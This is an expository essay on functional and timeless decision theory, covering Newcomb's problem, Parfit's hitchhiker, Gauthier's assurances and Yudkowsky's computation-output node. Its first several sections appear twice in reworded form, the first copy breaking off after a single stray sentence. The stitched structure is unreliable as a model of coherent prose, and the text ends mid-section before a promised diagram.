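# The timeless standpoint in functional decision theory: one decision procedure judged across all possible worlds

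## Before 2009: acts, plans and the moment at which a choice is judged

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented functional decision theory (FDT), which is disputed, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It developed from the timeless decision theory (TDT) that Yudkowsky worked out in 2009 and 2010. Most theories of choice evaluate acts, but FDT evaluates the output of a decision procedure, a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. More than one system can run the same procedure, and an observer can model it in advance, so its output can matter at places and times the agent never reaches. On this view, a rational agent picks the output that goes with the best world as a whole. Critics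 answer that a choice belongs to a particular moment and should be judged by what the agent can still bring about from then on.

The debate is older than either theory. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes, since 1969. They had also argued for decades about whether it can be rational to keep a burdensome promise after receiving the benefit of making it.

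### Two ways to imagine an act

Standard decision theory values an option by its expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes across the ways the world might be, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must depend on the option in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study, reasoning that studying is wasted effort both for someone who will pass and for someone who will fail. The student has forgotten that studying raises the chance of passing.

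Philosophers disagree about how to include that response. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent supposes *learning* that the act takes place, updates every other belief to fit, and evaluates how good the news is. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent imagines changing the act and whatever it causes, while holding everything else fixed. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it can when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next toss without influencing it.

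*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, puts the two theories side by side in roughly this form:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The formulas differ only in the probability. P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, which keeps every correlation between the act and the world. The expression do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a in the agent's model and recalculating only what lies causally downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares call the resulting picture a *hypothetical*. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, because the agent builds it from beliefs to value one option and then throws it away.

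### Newcomb's problem, the twins and the smoker

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. She has already gone. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

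| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent lets the probable contents of box B vary with the act, because the act is excellent evidence about the prediction:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in their EDT calculation, but get $990,000 from the same numbers in their FDT calculation.) With these payoffs, EDT favors one-boxing as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

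A CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, since nothing the agent does now can move money in or out of it. Let p be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which comes to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is. But a competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents typically find box B empty and get only $1,000.

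One-boxers think their choice is rational because they end up with more money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer facing an infallible predictor would have done better by taking both boxes. Neither argument seems likely to persuade the other side. The one-boxer would have done better only if the contents of the boxes stay fixed when we imagine a different choice, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

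Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis pointed out in the late 1970s that the same puzzle arises without an uncanny predictor, in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason alike. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting earns her $1,000 more either way, and defects. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent takes her own cooperation as evidence that her twin will cooperate too, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

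The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, favors CDT, although EDT has looked more profitable so far. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and separately gives a fatal cancer to 99% of those who have it, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes, gaining $1,000. An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that it has the lesion. If all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do, it calculates an expected value of $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem. It therefore abstains, giving up $1,000 without reducing its chance of cancer.

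The smoking case is weaker than its fame suggests. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case but call it badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation that deters them would disappear. Still, the case shows that many people want a theory that recommends both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper held that no rational agent could consistently do both.

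An argument that Yudkowsky and Soares take over from Yudkowsky's 2010 work suggests otherwise. Offer a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The other commits her to giving up smoking. She will sign the first at once, because signing causes box B to be filled, and turn down the second, because signing does nothing about the lesion. Even a causal decision theorist, then, has reason to treat predictors and lesions differently, at least early enough in the story. (FDT puts that difference into the hypothetical itself, so that no contract is needed.)

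### What to judge, and from where

The agent with the contract and the agent in front of the boxes are evaluating different things. An *act* is a single thing done on a single occasion, such as picking up both boxes. A *policy* specifies what to do for each possible observation, so with two possible observations and two available acts there are four policies. A *decision procedure* is more general still, because it works from beliefs and goals as well as observations, and so yields a policy for every problem the agent might meet. "Always do whatever has the best effects from now on" is a decision procedure. Two agents with different procedures can have the same policy in one problem and different policies in another.

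A separate question is which standpoint to judge from. Someone who takes the *local* standpoint judges an act by what it brings about for the agent, given all that the agent now knows. Someone who takes the *global* or *timeless* standpoint judges a decision procedure by how the whole world goes given its outputs, including what other people do because they foresaw those outputs.

These distinctions are separate, since someone can evaluate policies without taking up the global standpoint. The CDT agent who signs the contract, for example, is choosing a policy, but she chooses it locally, because signing is an act that has good effects from the moment of signing onwards. She would have refused the contract if she had met it an hour after the prediction, whereas this delay would make no difference from the global standpoint.

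Defenders of CDT can hold the local view and still say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational. When they call two-boxing rational, they are evaluating the act given the agent's circumstances and setting aside any earlier failure to prepare. This position is coherent, and it makes the rationality of an act depend entirely on when the agent starts to think.

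### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit shows most clearly how the two standpoints differ. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined breaking down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver will take him home for a large reward, but Parfit cannot pay it until they arrive, and he cannot lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying, and the driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine there. Nobody can enforce the payment, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

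Compare two agents in the desert, one who will pay on arrival and one who will not, and suppose that the driver is equally good at reading both:

Will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Will not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Anyone in the desert would rather be the payer, by $979,010. Once the agent is in the city, however, she has already been rescued, so paying costs $1,000 and gains her nothing. A CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, which may be surprising after Newcomb's problem. She already knows that she has reached the city, so learning that she pays would tell her only that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent of either kind who understands herself knows in the desert that she will refuse, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her in the desert.

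Parfit's hitchhiker does not separate EDT from CDT as Newcomb's problem does. The two theories differ over which facts should vary with the act, but under both, the agent updates on everything she has observed and then evaluates only the outcomes that are still possible. Refusing to pay is correct by that evaluation. From the global standpoint, the evaluation leaves out most of what was at stake, because the driver decided whether to stop by predicting whether the agent would pay at the cash machine.

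Our intuitions about the case may be partly moral. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people want to pay because they think it shabby to cheat someone who saved their life. A theory of rational choice should give the same answer even if you owed the driver nothing.

### Promises, threats and plans

David Gauthier tried to answer on those terms. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both do better if they work together on both harvests. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, feels nothing for his neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once his own crop is in, helping her in return would only leave him worse off. She foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone. Gauthier writes of "assurances" rather than "promises" to keep morality out of the argument.

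Gauthier argued that the retiring farmer goes wrong by assessing each act separately. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who will honour an assurance can give a sincere one, and so gets help with his harvest. Returning the help is then rational even though, at that moment, some other act would serve him better. Gauthier drew the same conclusion about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a rich man who is good at reading intentions pays $1,000,000 at midnight to anyone who at that moment intends to drink a nasty but harmless toxin in the morning. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink the toxin once the money was in the bank, but Gauthier thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

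This comes close to judging decision procedures globally, but Gauthier held that an agent should honour an assurance only if doing so still leaves her better off than if she had never given one. In his example, mutual help will be worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, against 5 if he gets no help. Beforehand, a firm assurance has an expected value of 6.4 to him, so it looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, he faces 0 where he could have had 5, and on Gauthier's test he should back out. His neighbour knows this. An assurance he would break when unlucky is worth 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets by working alone, so the deal fails. From the global standpoint, the farmer would help even when unlucky, because his readiness to do so secures the deal.

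Gauthier once held a similar view but gave it up because of threats. When a threat fails, the person who made it must either lose face or do something that harms her and gains her nothing, and he could not accept that her earlier calculation should bind her however great the harm. He allowed that a general policy of giving assurances, or of making threats, can justify individual losses as long as the agent is still better off than she would have been with no policy. An "apocalyptic" threat, whose execution would wipe out every benefit of the policy, fails even this test. He finally conceded that no account of reasons can make a life go best as judged from every point in time.

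Parfit thought that Gauthier had gone wrong much earlier. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that will sometimes make one act against one's interests, but denied that this makes the acts rational. In one of his cases, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug is rational. But while the drug lasts, the man also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational too.

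In another case, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and regularly threatens to set it off. The other, to avoid becoming a slave, has become someone who ignores threats. One day, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, and ignoring the threat now means death. Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is an advantage. But Parfit pointed out that Gauthier could then no longer defend keeping promises as rational, which he wanted to do, because being trustworthy is an advantage while one is negotiating but not when the time comes to keep the promise. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, for example, he no longer benefits from being honest.

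I don't think the robber is much of a problem for the global standpoint.

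## Before 2009: acts, plans and the moment at which a choice is judged

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, presented a disputed new theory of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT) is the timeless decision theory (TDT) that Yudkowsky developed in 2009 and 2010. Most theories of choice evaluate acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate the output of a decision procedure, meaning the rule, seen as a mathematical function, that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. More than one system can run the same rule, and an observer can model it in advance, so its output can matter at places and times where the agent is never present.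 On this view, a rational agent picks the output that goes with the best world as a whole. Critics answer that a choice is made at a particular moment and should be judged by what the agent can still bring about from then on.

The dispute predates both theories. Philosophers had argued since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle involving two boxes, and for decades about whether it can be rational to keep a burdensome promise after receiving the benefit.

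### Two ways to imagine an act

Standard decision theory values an option by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its outcomes across the ways the world might be, each weighted by its probability. Those probabilities must depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether one will pass or fail, and so decides not to study. The student overlooks the fact that studying raises the chance of passing.

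Philosophers disagree about what else an agent should suppose changes when it considers an act. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent supposes it has learned that the act takes place, updates its other beliefs to fit, and asks how good that news would be. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent imagines changing the act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next toss without influencing it.

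*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, puts the two theories in roughly this form:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The formulas differ only in the probability. P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, which keeps every correlation between the act and the world. The expression do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a in the agent's model and recalculating only what lies causally downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result a *hypothetical*. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, because the agent builds it from beliefs to value one option and then no longer needs it.

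### Newcomb's problem, the twins and the smoker

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and gone. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

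| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent lets the probable contents of box B vary with the act, because the act is excellent evidence about the prediction:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in their EDT calculation, but get $990,000 from the same numbers in their FDT calculation.) With these payoffs, the agent would still take one box if the predictor's accuracy were anything above 50.05%.

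A CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, since nothing it does now can change them. Let p be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which comes to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. But a competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents typically find box B empty and get only $1,000.

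One-boxers think their larger winnings show that one-boxing is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality, and that even a one-boxer facing an infallible predictor would have done better by taking both boxes. This exchange seems unlikely to persuade either side, because they disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. The one-boxer would have done better by taking both if the contents of the boxes stay the same, but not if they change with the choice.

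The same puzzle can arise without an uncanny predictor. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis pointed out in the late 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure. An agent and her twin, who both know that they reason alike, sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed, finds defection $1,000 better either way, and defects. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. An EDT agent treats her own cooperation as evidence that her twin cooperates too, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

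The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, favors CDT, although EDT has looked like the better way to get rich so far. The problem imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and separately gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes, gaining $1,000. An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that it has the lesion. If all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so the EDT agent gives up a pleasure without reducing its risk of cancer.

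The case is weaker than its fame suggests. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, and that smoking tells her nothing more. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case but also call it badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters them from smoking would disappear. But it does show that many people want a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. Gibbard and Harper held that no rational agent could consistently do both.

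An argument that Yudkowsky and Soares take over from Yudkowsky's 2010 work suggests otherwise. Offer a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The other commits her to giving up smoking. She will sign the one-boxing contract at once, because her signature leads the predictor to fill box B, and turn down the other, because a signature does nothing about a lesion. Even a causal decision theorist, then, has reason to treat predictors and lesions differently, at least early enough in the story. (FDT puts that difference into the hypothetical itself, so that the agent needs no contract.)

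### What to judge, and from where

The agent with the contract and the agent in front of the boxes are evaluating different things. An *act* is something done on one occasion, such as picking up both boxes. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an act for each possible observation, so with two possible observations and two available acts there are four policies. A *decision procedure* is more general still. It uses beliefs and goals as well as observations, and so yields a policy for every problem the agent might meet. "Always do whatever has the best effects from now on" is a decision procedure. Two agents with different procedures can have the same policy in one problem and different policies in another.

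Choices can also be judged from different standpoints. From the *local* standpoint, one judges an act by what it brings about for the agent, given all that the agent now knows. From the *global* or *timeless* standpoint, one judges a decision procedure by how the whole world goes given its outputs, including what other people do because they foresaw those outputs.

These distinctions are separate, and an agent can evaluate policies without taking up the global standpoint. The CDT agent who signs the contract, for example, is choosing a policy, but she chooses it locally, because signing is an act with good effects from the moment of signing onwards. She would have refused the same contract an hour after the prediction, whereas that delay makes no difference from the global standpoint.

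Defenders of CDT can hold a considered version of the local view, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. When they call two-boxing rational, they are judging the act given the agent's circumstances and setting aside any earlier failure to prepare. This position is coherent, but it implies that an agent can rationally want a disposition and still act irrationally every time she follows it.

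### Parfit's hitchhiker

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the case in which the two standpoints differ most clearly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined breaking down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver will take him home for a large reward, but Parfit cannot pay until they arrive, and he cannot lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying, and the driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 from a cash machine there. Nobody can enforce the payment, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

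Compare two agents in the desert, one who will pay on arrival and one who will not, and suppose that the driver is equally good at reading both:

Will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Will not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Anyone in the desert would rather be the payer, whose expected outcome is better by $979,010. Once the agent reaches the city, the driver has kept her side of the bargain, so paying costs the agent $1,000 and gains her nothing. A CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, which may be surprising after Newcomb's problem. She already knows that she has reached the city, so paying would give her no further evidence that she is rescued and would only leave her $1,000 poorer. An agent of either kind who understands herself knows beforehand that she will refuse. She cannot honestly say that she will pay, so the driver leaves her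 in the desert.

The hitchhiker problem therefore divides people differently from Newcomb's problem. EDT and CDT disagree about which facts should vary with the act, but both have the agent take in everything she has observed and then value the outcomes that remain possible. By that standard, refusing to pay is correct. From the global standpoint, that evaluation leaves out most of what was at stake, because the driver decided whether to stop based on what she expected the agent to do at the cash machine.

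Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones of the case sway people's intuitions towards paying, since someone who refuses betrays the person who saved her life. An argument that paying is *rational* can't rely on those moral intuitions.

### Promises, threats and plans

In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) retold David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by helping each other harvest than by working alone. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, feels nothing for his neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once his own crop is in, returning the favour would take work and gain him nothing. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone. Gauthier writes of "assurances" rather than promises, to keep morality out of the discussion.

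Gauthier thought the retiring farmer goes wrong by assessing each act separately. He argued that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who will honour an assurance can give a sincere one, and so gets help with his harvest. Returning that help is then rational, even though some other act would serve him better at that moment. Gauthier drew the same conclusion about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich man who is good at reading intentions will pay you $1,000,000 at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin makes people miserably ill for a day. Kavka thought that drinking it could not be rational once the money was in the bank, but Gauthier thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

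This comes close to judging decision procedures globally, but Gauthier held that an agent should honour an assurance only if doing so still leaves her better off than if she had never given one. In one of his examples, mutual help will be worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, against 5 if he gets no help. Beforehand, he expects 6.4 from a firm assurance, so it looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, he faces 0 where he could have had 5, and on Gauthier's test he should back out. The neighbour knows this. She expects 8 from an assurance that lapses if he is unlucky and 9 from working alone, so the deal collapses. From the global standpoint, the farmer would help even when unlucky, because his readiness to do so secures the deal.

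Gauthier had once let the earlier calculation decide, but he gave that up because of threats. Someone whose threat has failed knows that making it was a mistake, and Gauthier could no longer see how carrying it out would serve her aims when it would leave her worse off. He allowed that a general policy of giving assurances, or of making threats, can justify individual losses as long as the agent is still better off than she would have been with no policy. An "apocalyptic" threat fails even this test, because carrying it out would wipe out every benefit of the policy. He ended by conceding that no account of reasons can guarantee the best expected life as judged from every point in time.

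Parfit thought Gauthier had gone wrong much earlier. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that will sometimes make one act against one's interests, but denied that this makes the acts rational. In a case he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while the drug lasts, the man also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and on Gauthier's view that would be rational too.

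In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, and the other, to avoid becoming a slave, has become someone who ignores threats. One day, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Ignoring the threat now means death. Gauthier could weaken his claim and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is an advantage. But Parfit pointed out that Gauthier could then no longer defend keeping promises as rational, which he wanted to do, because being trustworthy is an advantage while one is negotiating but no longer is when the time comes to keep the promise. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the city, for example, being honest has already secured the ride.

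The robber case is no objection to the view that the hitchhiker should pay. The robber gives up because he cannot coerce a madman, and he would leave just as quickly if the manuscripts survived, whereas the driver stops because she foresees the payment itself. The coconut case is harder to set aside, since being ready to ignore threats is what normally makes them pointless.

Edward McClennen challenged an assumption behind Parfit's side of the argument, that an agent may reopen the question at each new moment. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) called this assumption separability. It holds that an agent should choose at a later point whatever she would choose if she faced the same options with no history behind them. He explained the alternative through Ulysses and the Sirens. A myopic Ulysses plans to sail straight past, hears the song and changes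 course. A sophisticated one foresees his change of heart and has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute one makes the plan and keeps to it. Ropes and hired agents cost money, restrict freedom and leave no room to adapt, so the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by the standards of both his earlier and later selves. He can still drop the plan if he learns something new, but not merely because his perspective has changed.

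*The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, sets out the obvious objection that people can make resolutions, but when the time comes they will choose as if they had made none, and so do no better than myopic choosers. McClennen replied in 1993 that the only obstacle for the resolute chooser is her own habit of reopening the question, and that decision theorists already assume people can drop the myopic habit once they see that it leaves them worse off. That seems a fair reply about feasibility, but Parfit could still say that the resolute chooser has only acquired another useful disposition to act irrationally.

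All three philosophers rely on something that happened earlier. Gauthier's farmer has given an assurance, McClennen's Ulysses has adopted a plan, and Parfit's man has swallowed a drug. Suppose instead that someone who has made no promises or plans meets Newcomb's boxes without warning, after the predictor has studied her and left. Under Gauthier's 1994 rule, read literally, an agent with no past commitment bearing on the choice should do whatever is best from now on, which here means taking both boxes. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to plans she has adopted, but this agent has none. Parfit can tell her what sort of person it would have been rational to become.

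Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) does without the earlier commitment. Drescher, a computer scientist, started from determinism, and in a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he argued that even a deterministic universe has room for machines that make choices. In the book, he argues that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. Suppose two people who reason alike play a prisoner's dilemma once. If defecting is the right choice for one, it is the right choice for the other. One player's cooperation does not cause the other's, but it can entail it, and Drescher holds that this is enough to make cooperation a way for a player to get what they want. He calls the idea "acausal self-interest". The argument doesn't depend on anyone having made a promise, so it applies just as well to an agent who woke up a minute ago.

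It is hard to say what makes such a link more than a correlation. In the smoking problem, smoking goes with cancer as reliably as one twin's cooperation goes with the other's, but that is no reason to abstain. Drescher argued from cases and did not reduce the answer to a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares name both Drescher and Gauthier among their predecessors, and claim as their own contribution a single rule that an agent can apply to each new problem without advance preparation.

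## 2009 and 2010: timeless decision theory and the choice of a computation's output

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gave such a formula in one sentence, after other users of the web forum LessWrong had spent some time guessing at a theory he had mentioned but not written down. The sentence begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends this to every other instance or simulation of that computation. His long paper *Timeless Decision Theory* followed in 2010.

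Multiplying 123 by 456 is an abstract computation in this sense, because the answer is 56,088 no matter who or what computes it. Yudkowsky's idea is that an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem is also the answer to a computation, one that works out which action the agent's beliefs and goals single out. A predictor who modelled the agent accurately has already done the same computation. The agent should therefore consider what would happen if the answer were "one box", and let the prediction vary along with the act.

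### What "timeless" means

The name is related to posts about physics that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. One of them, *Timeless Physics*, presented the physicist Julian Barbour's proposal that physics needs no separate variable for time, because the arrangement of everything in the universe, including clocks and memories, already determines what time it is. Yudkowsky warned that no experiment had confirmed this. He added his own argument, which he recalled reaching while working on his decision theory, that the world can differ from one time to another but its state at any single time never changes. A lamp that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 has changed, but nobody has ever seen its state at 7:02 change. Similarly, when you remember an unpaid bill and pay it, you change what you expect of tomorrow, but you don't change tomorrow itself, since it happens only one way.

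According to LessWrong's summary of *Timeless Control*, a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky held that we can drop time and still keep causality, and with it the ideas of control and decision. Someone who objects that there is nothing to decide because the outcome was "always determined" is mixing a description from outside time with one from inside it. The future can depend on a choice even though the choice doesn't change it from one future into another.

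The decision theory does not depend on Barbour's physics, which appears nowhere in its formula, so a reader who believes that time flows can still accept it. The theory is timeless in the sense that a computation's output has no date. The product of 123 and 456 was 56,088 before anyone calculated it, and a calculator built tomorrow will show the same number. Last week's prediction and today's act can therefore both depend on the same output without any signal having to travel backwards in time. Yudkowsky also used "timeless" for a kind of consistency in which the agent should give the same answer at different times, and so never need to rewrite itself in between.

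### A node for an unknown answer

TDT builds on Judea Pearl's causal networks, in which each node represents a fact about the world and arrows run to it from the facts that directly cause it. Suppose someone writes a letter and sends one copy to Mars and another to Venus in sealed envelopes. If you haven't read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one, but if you already know what the letter says, opening one gives you no new information about the other. In the standard terminology, knowing the common cause *screens off* its effects from each other.

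Yudkowsky replaced the envelopes with two calculators, one bound for Mars and the other for Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You inspect them completely before launch but do not work out the answer yourself. Since you then know everything about their common physical causes, the rule for networks implies that your remaining doubts about the two displays should be independent. But they aren't, because if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus, even though no light has had time to pass between them.

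Yudkowsky concluded that the network is missing a common ancestor, a node for the answer to the calculation. You know how to find the answer but have not found it, which is called *logical uncertainty*. Adding the node also gives sensible results when machines are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, you will probably trust the two and conclude that a transistor in the third failed.

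This part of the argument is about belief, so a committed two-boxer also has to account for the calculators. But she could draw the extra node and still intervene only on her physical act. Yudkowsky argues for intervening on the extra node instead in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), which began as a reply to Drescher. An agent might know all of its own source code and the predictor's and still not know what it will do. Its uncertainty about its act is then correlated with its uncertainty about box B, even though neither causes the other and the agent has already accounted for every physical common cause. The only common ancestor left is the unknown output of the agent's own computation.

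Even so, one need not treat the output as the thing chosen. Yudkowsky defended that step partly by its results. He thought that nobody can observe a counterfactual, and that we are free to construe counterfactuals in whatever way makes agents win. A causal decision theorist will deny that we have this freedom.

### Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem

To build a timeless decision diagram, the agent proceeds as follows:

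1. Draw the ordinary causal network for the problem, including whatever shaped the agent.
2. Add a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to everything that runs or models that computation.
3. Fill in what the agent knows about the computation's starting state, including its own beliefs and desires.
4. For each option, set the output node to that option and cut the arrows leading into it.
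5. Recalculate everything downstream of the node and leave everything upstream alone.

Newcomb's problem then has two paths leading away from the output:

output → the agent's act → payoff

output → the prediction → contents of box B → payoff

The predictor also studied the agent's starting state, but the agent already filled that in at step 3, so it adds no further information. The probability that box B is full is 99% if the agent sets the output to "one box" and 1% if it sets the output to "two boxes". The expected values are therefore the same as EDT's, but EDT gets them by treating the act as evidence.

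Solomon's problem is the family of cases to which the smoking lesion belongs, named after a story by Gibbard and Harper about King Solomon. Yudkowsky's version in the 2010 paper concerns chewing gum. A study finds that about nine in ten people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, against about one in ten of those who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a certain gene, and breaks down the deaths:

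| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

The gene makes people want gum and also makes them prone to abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. The diagram looks like this:

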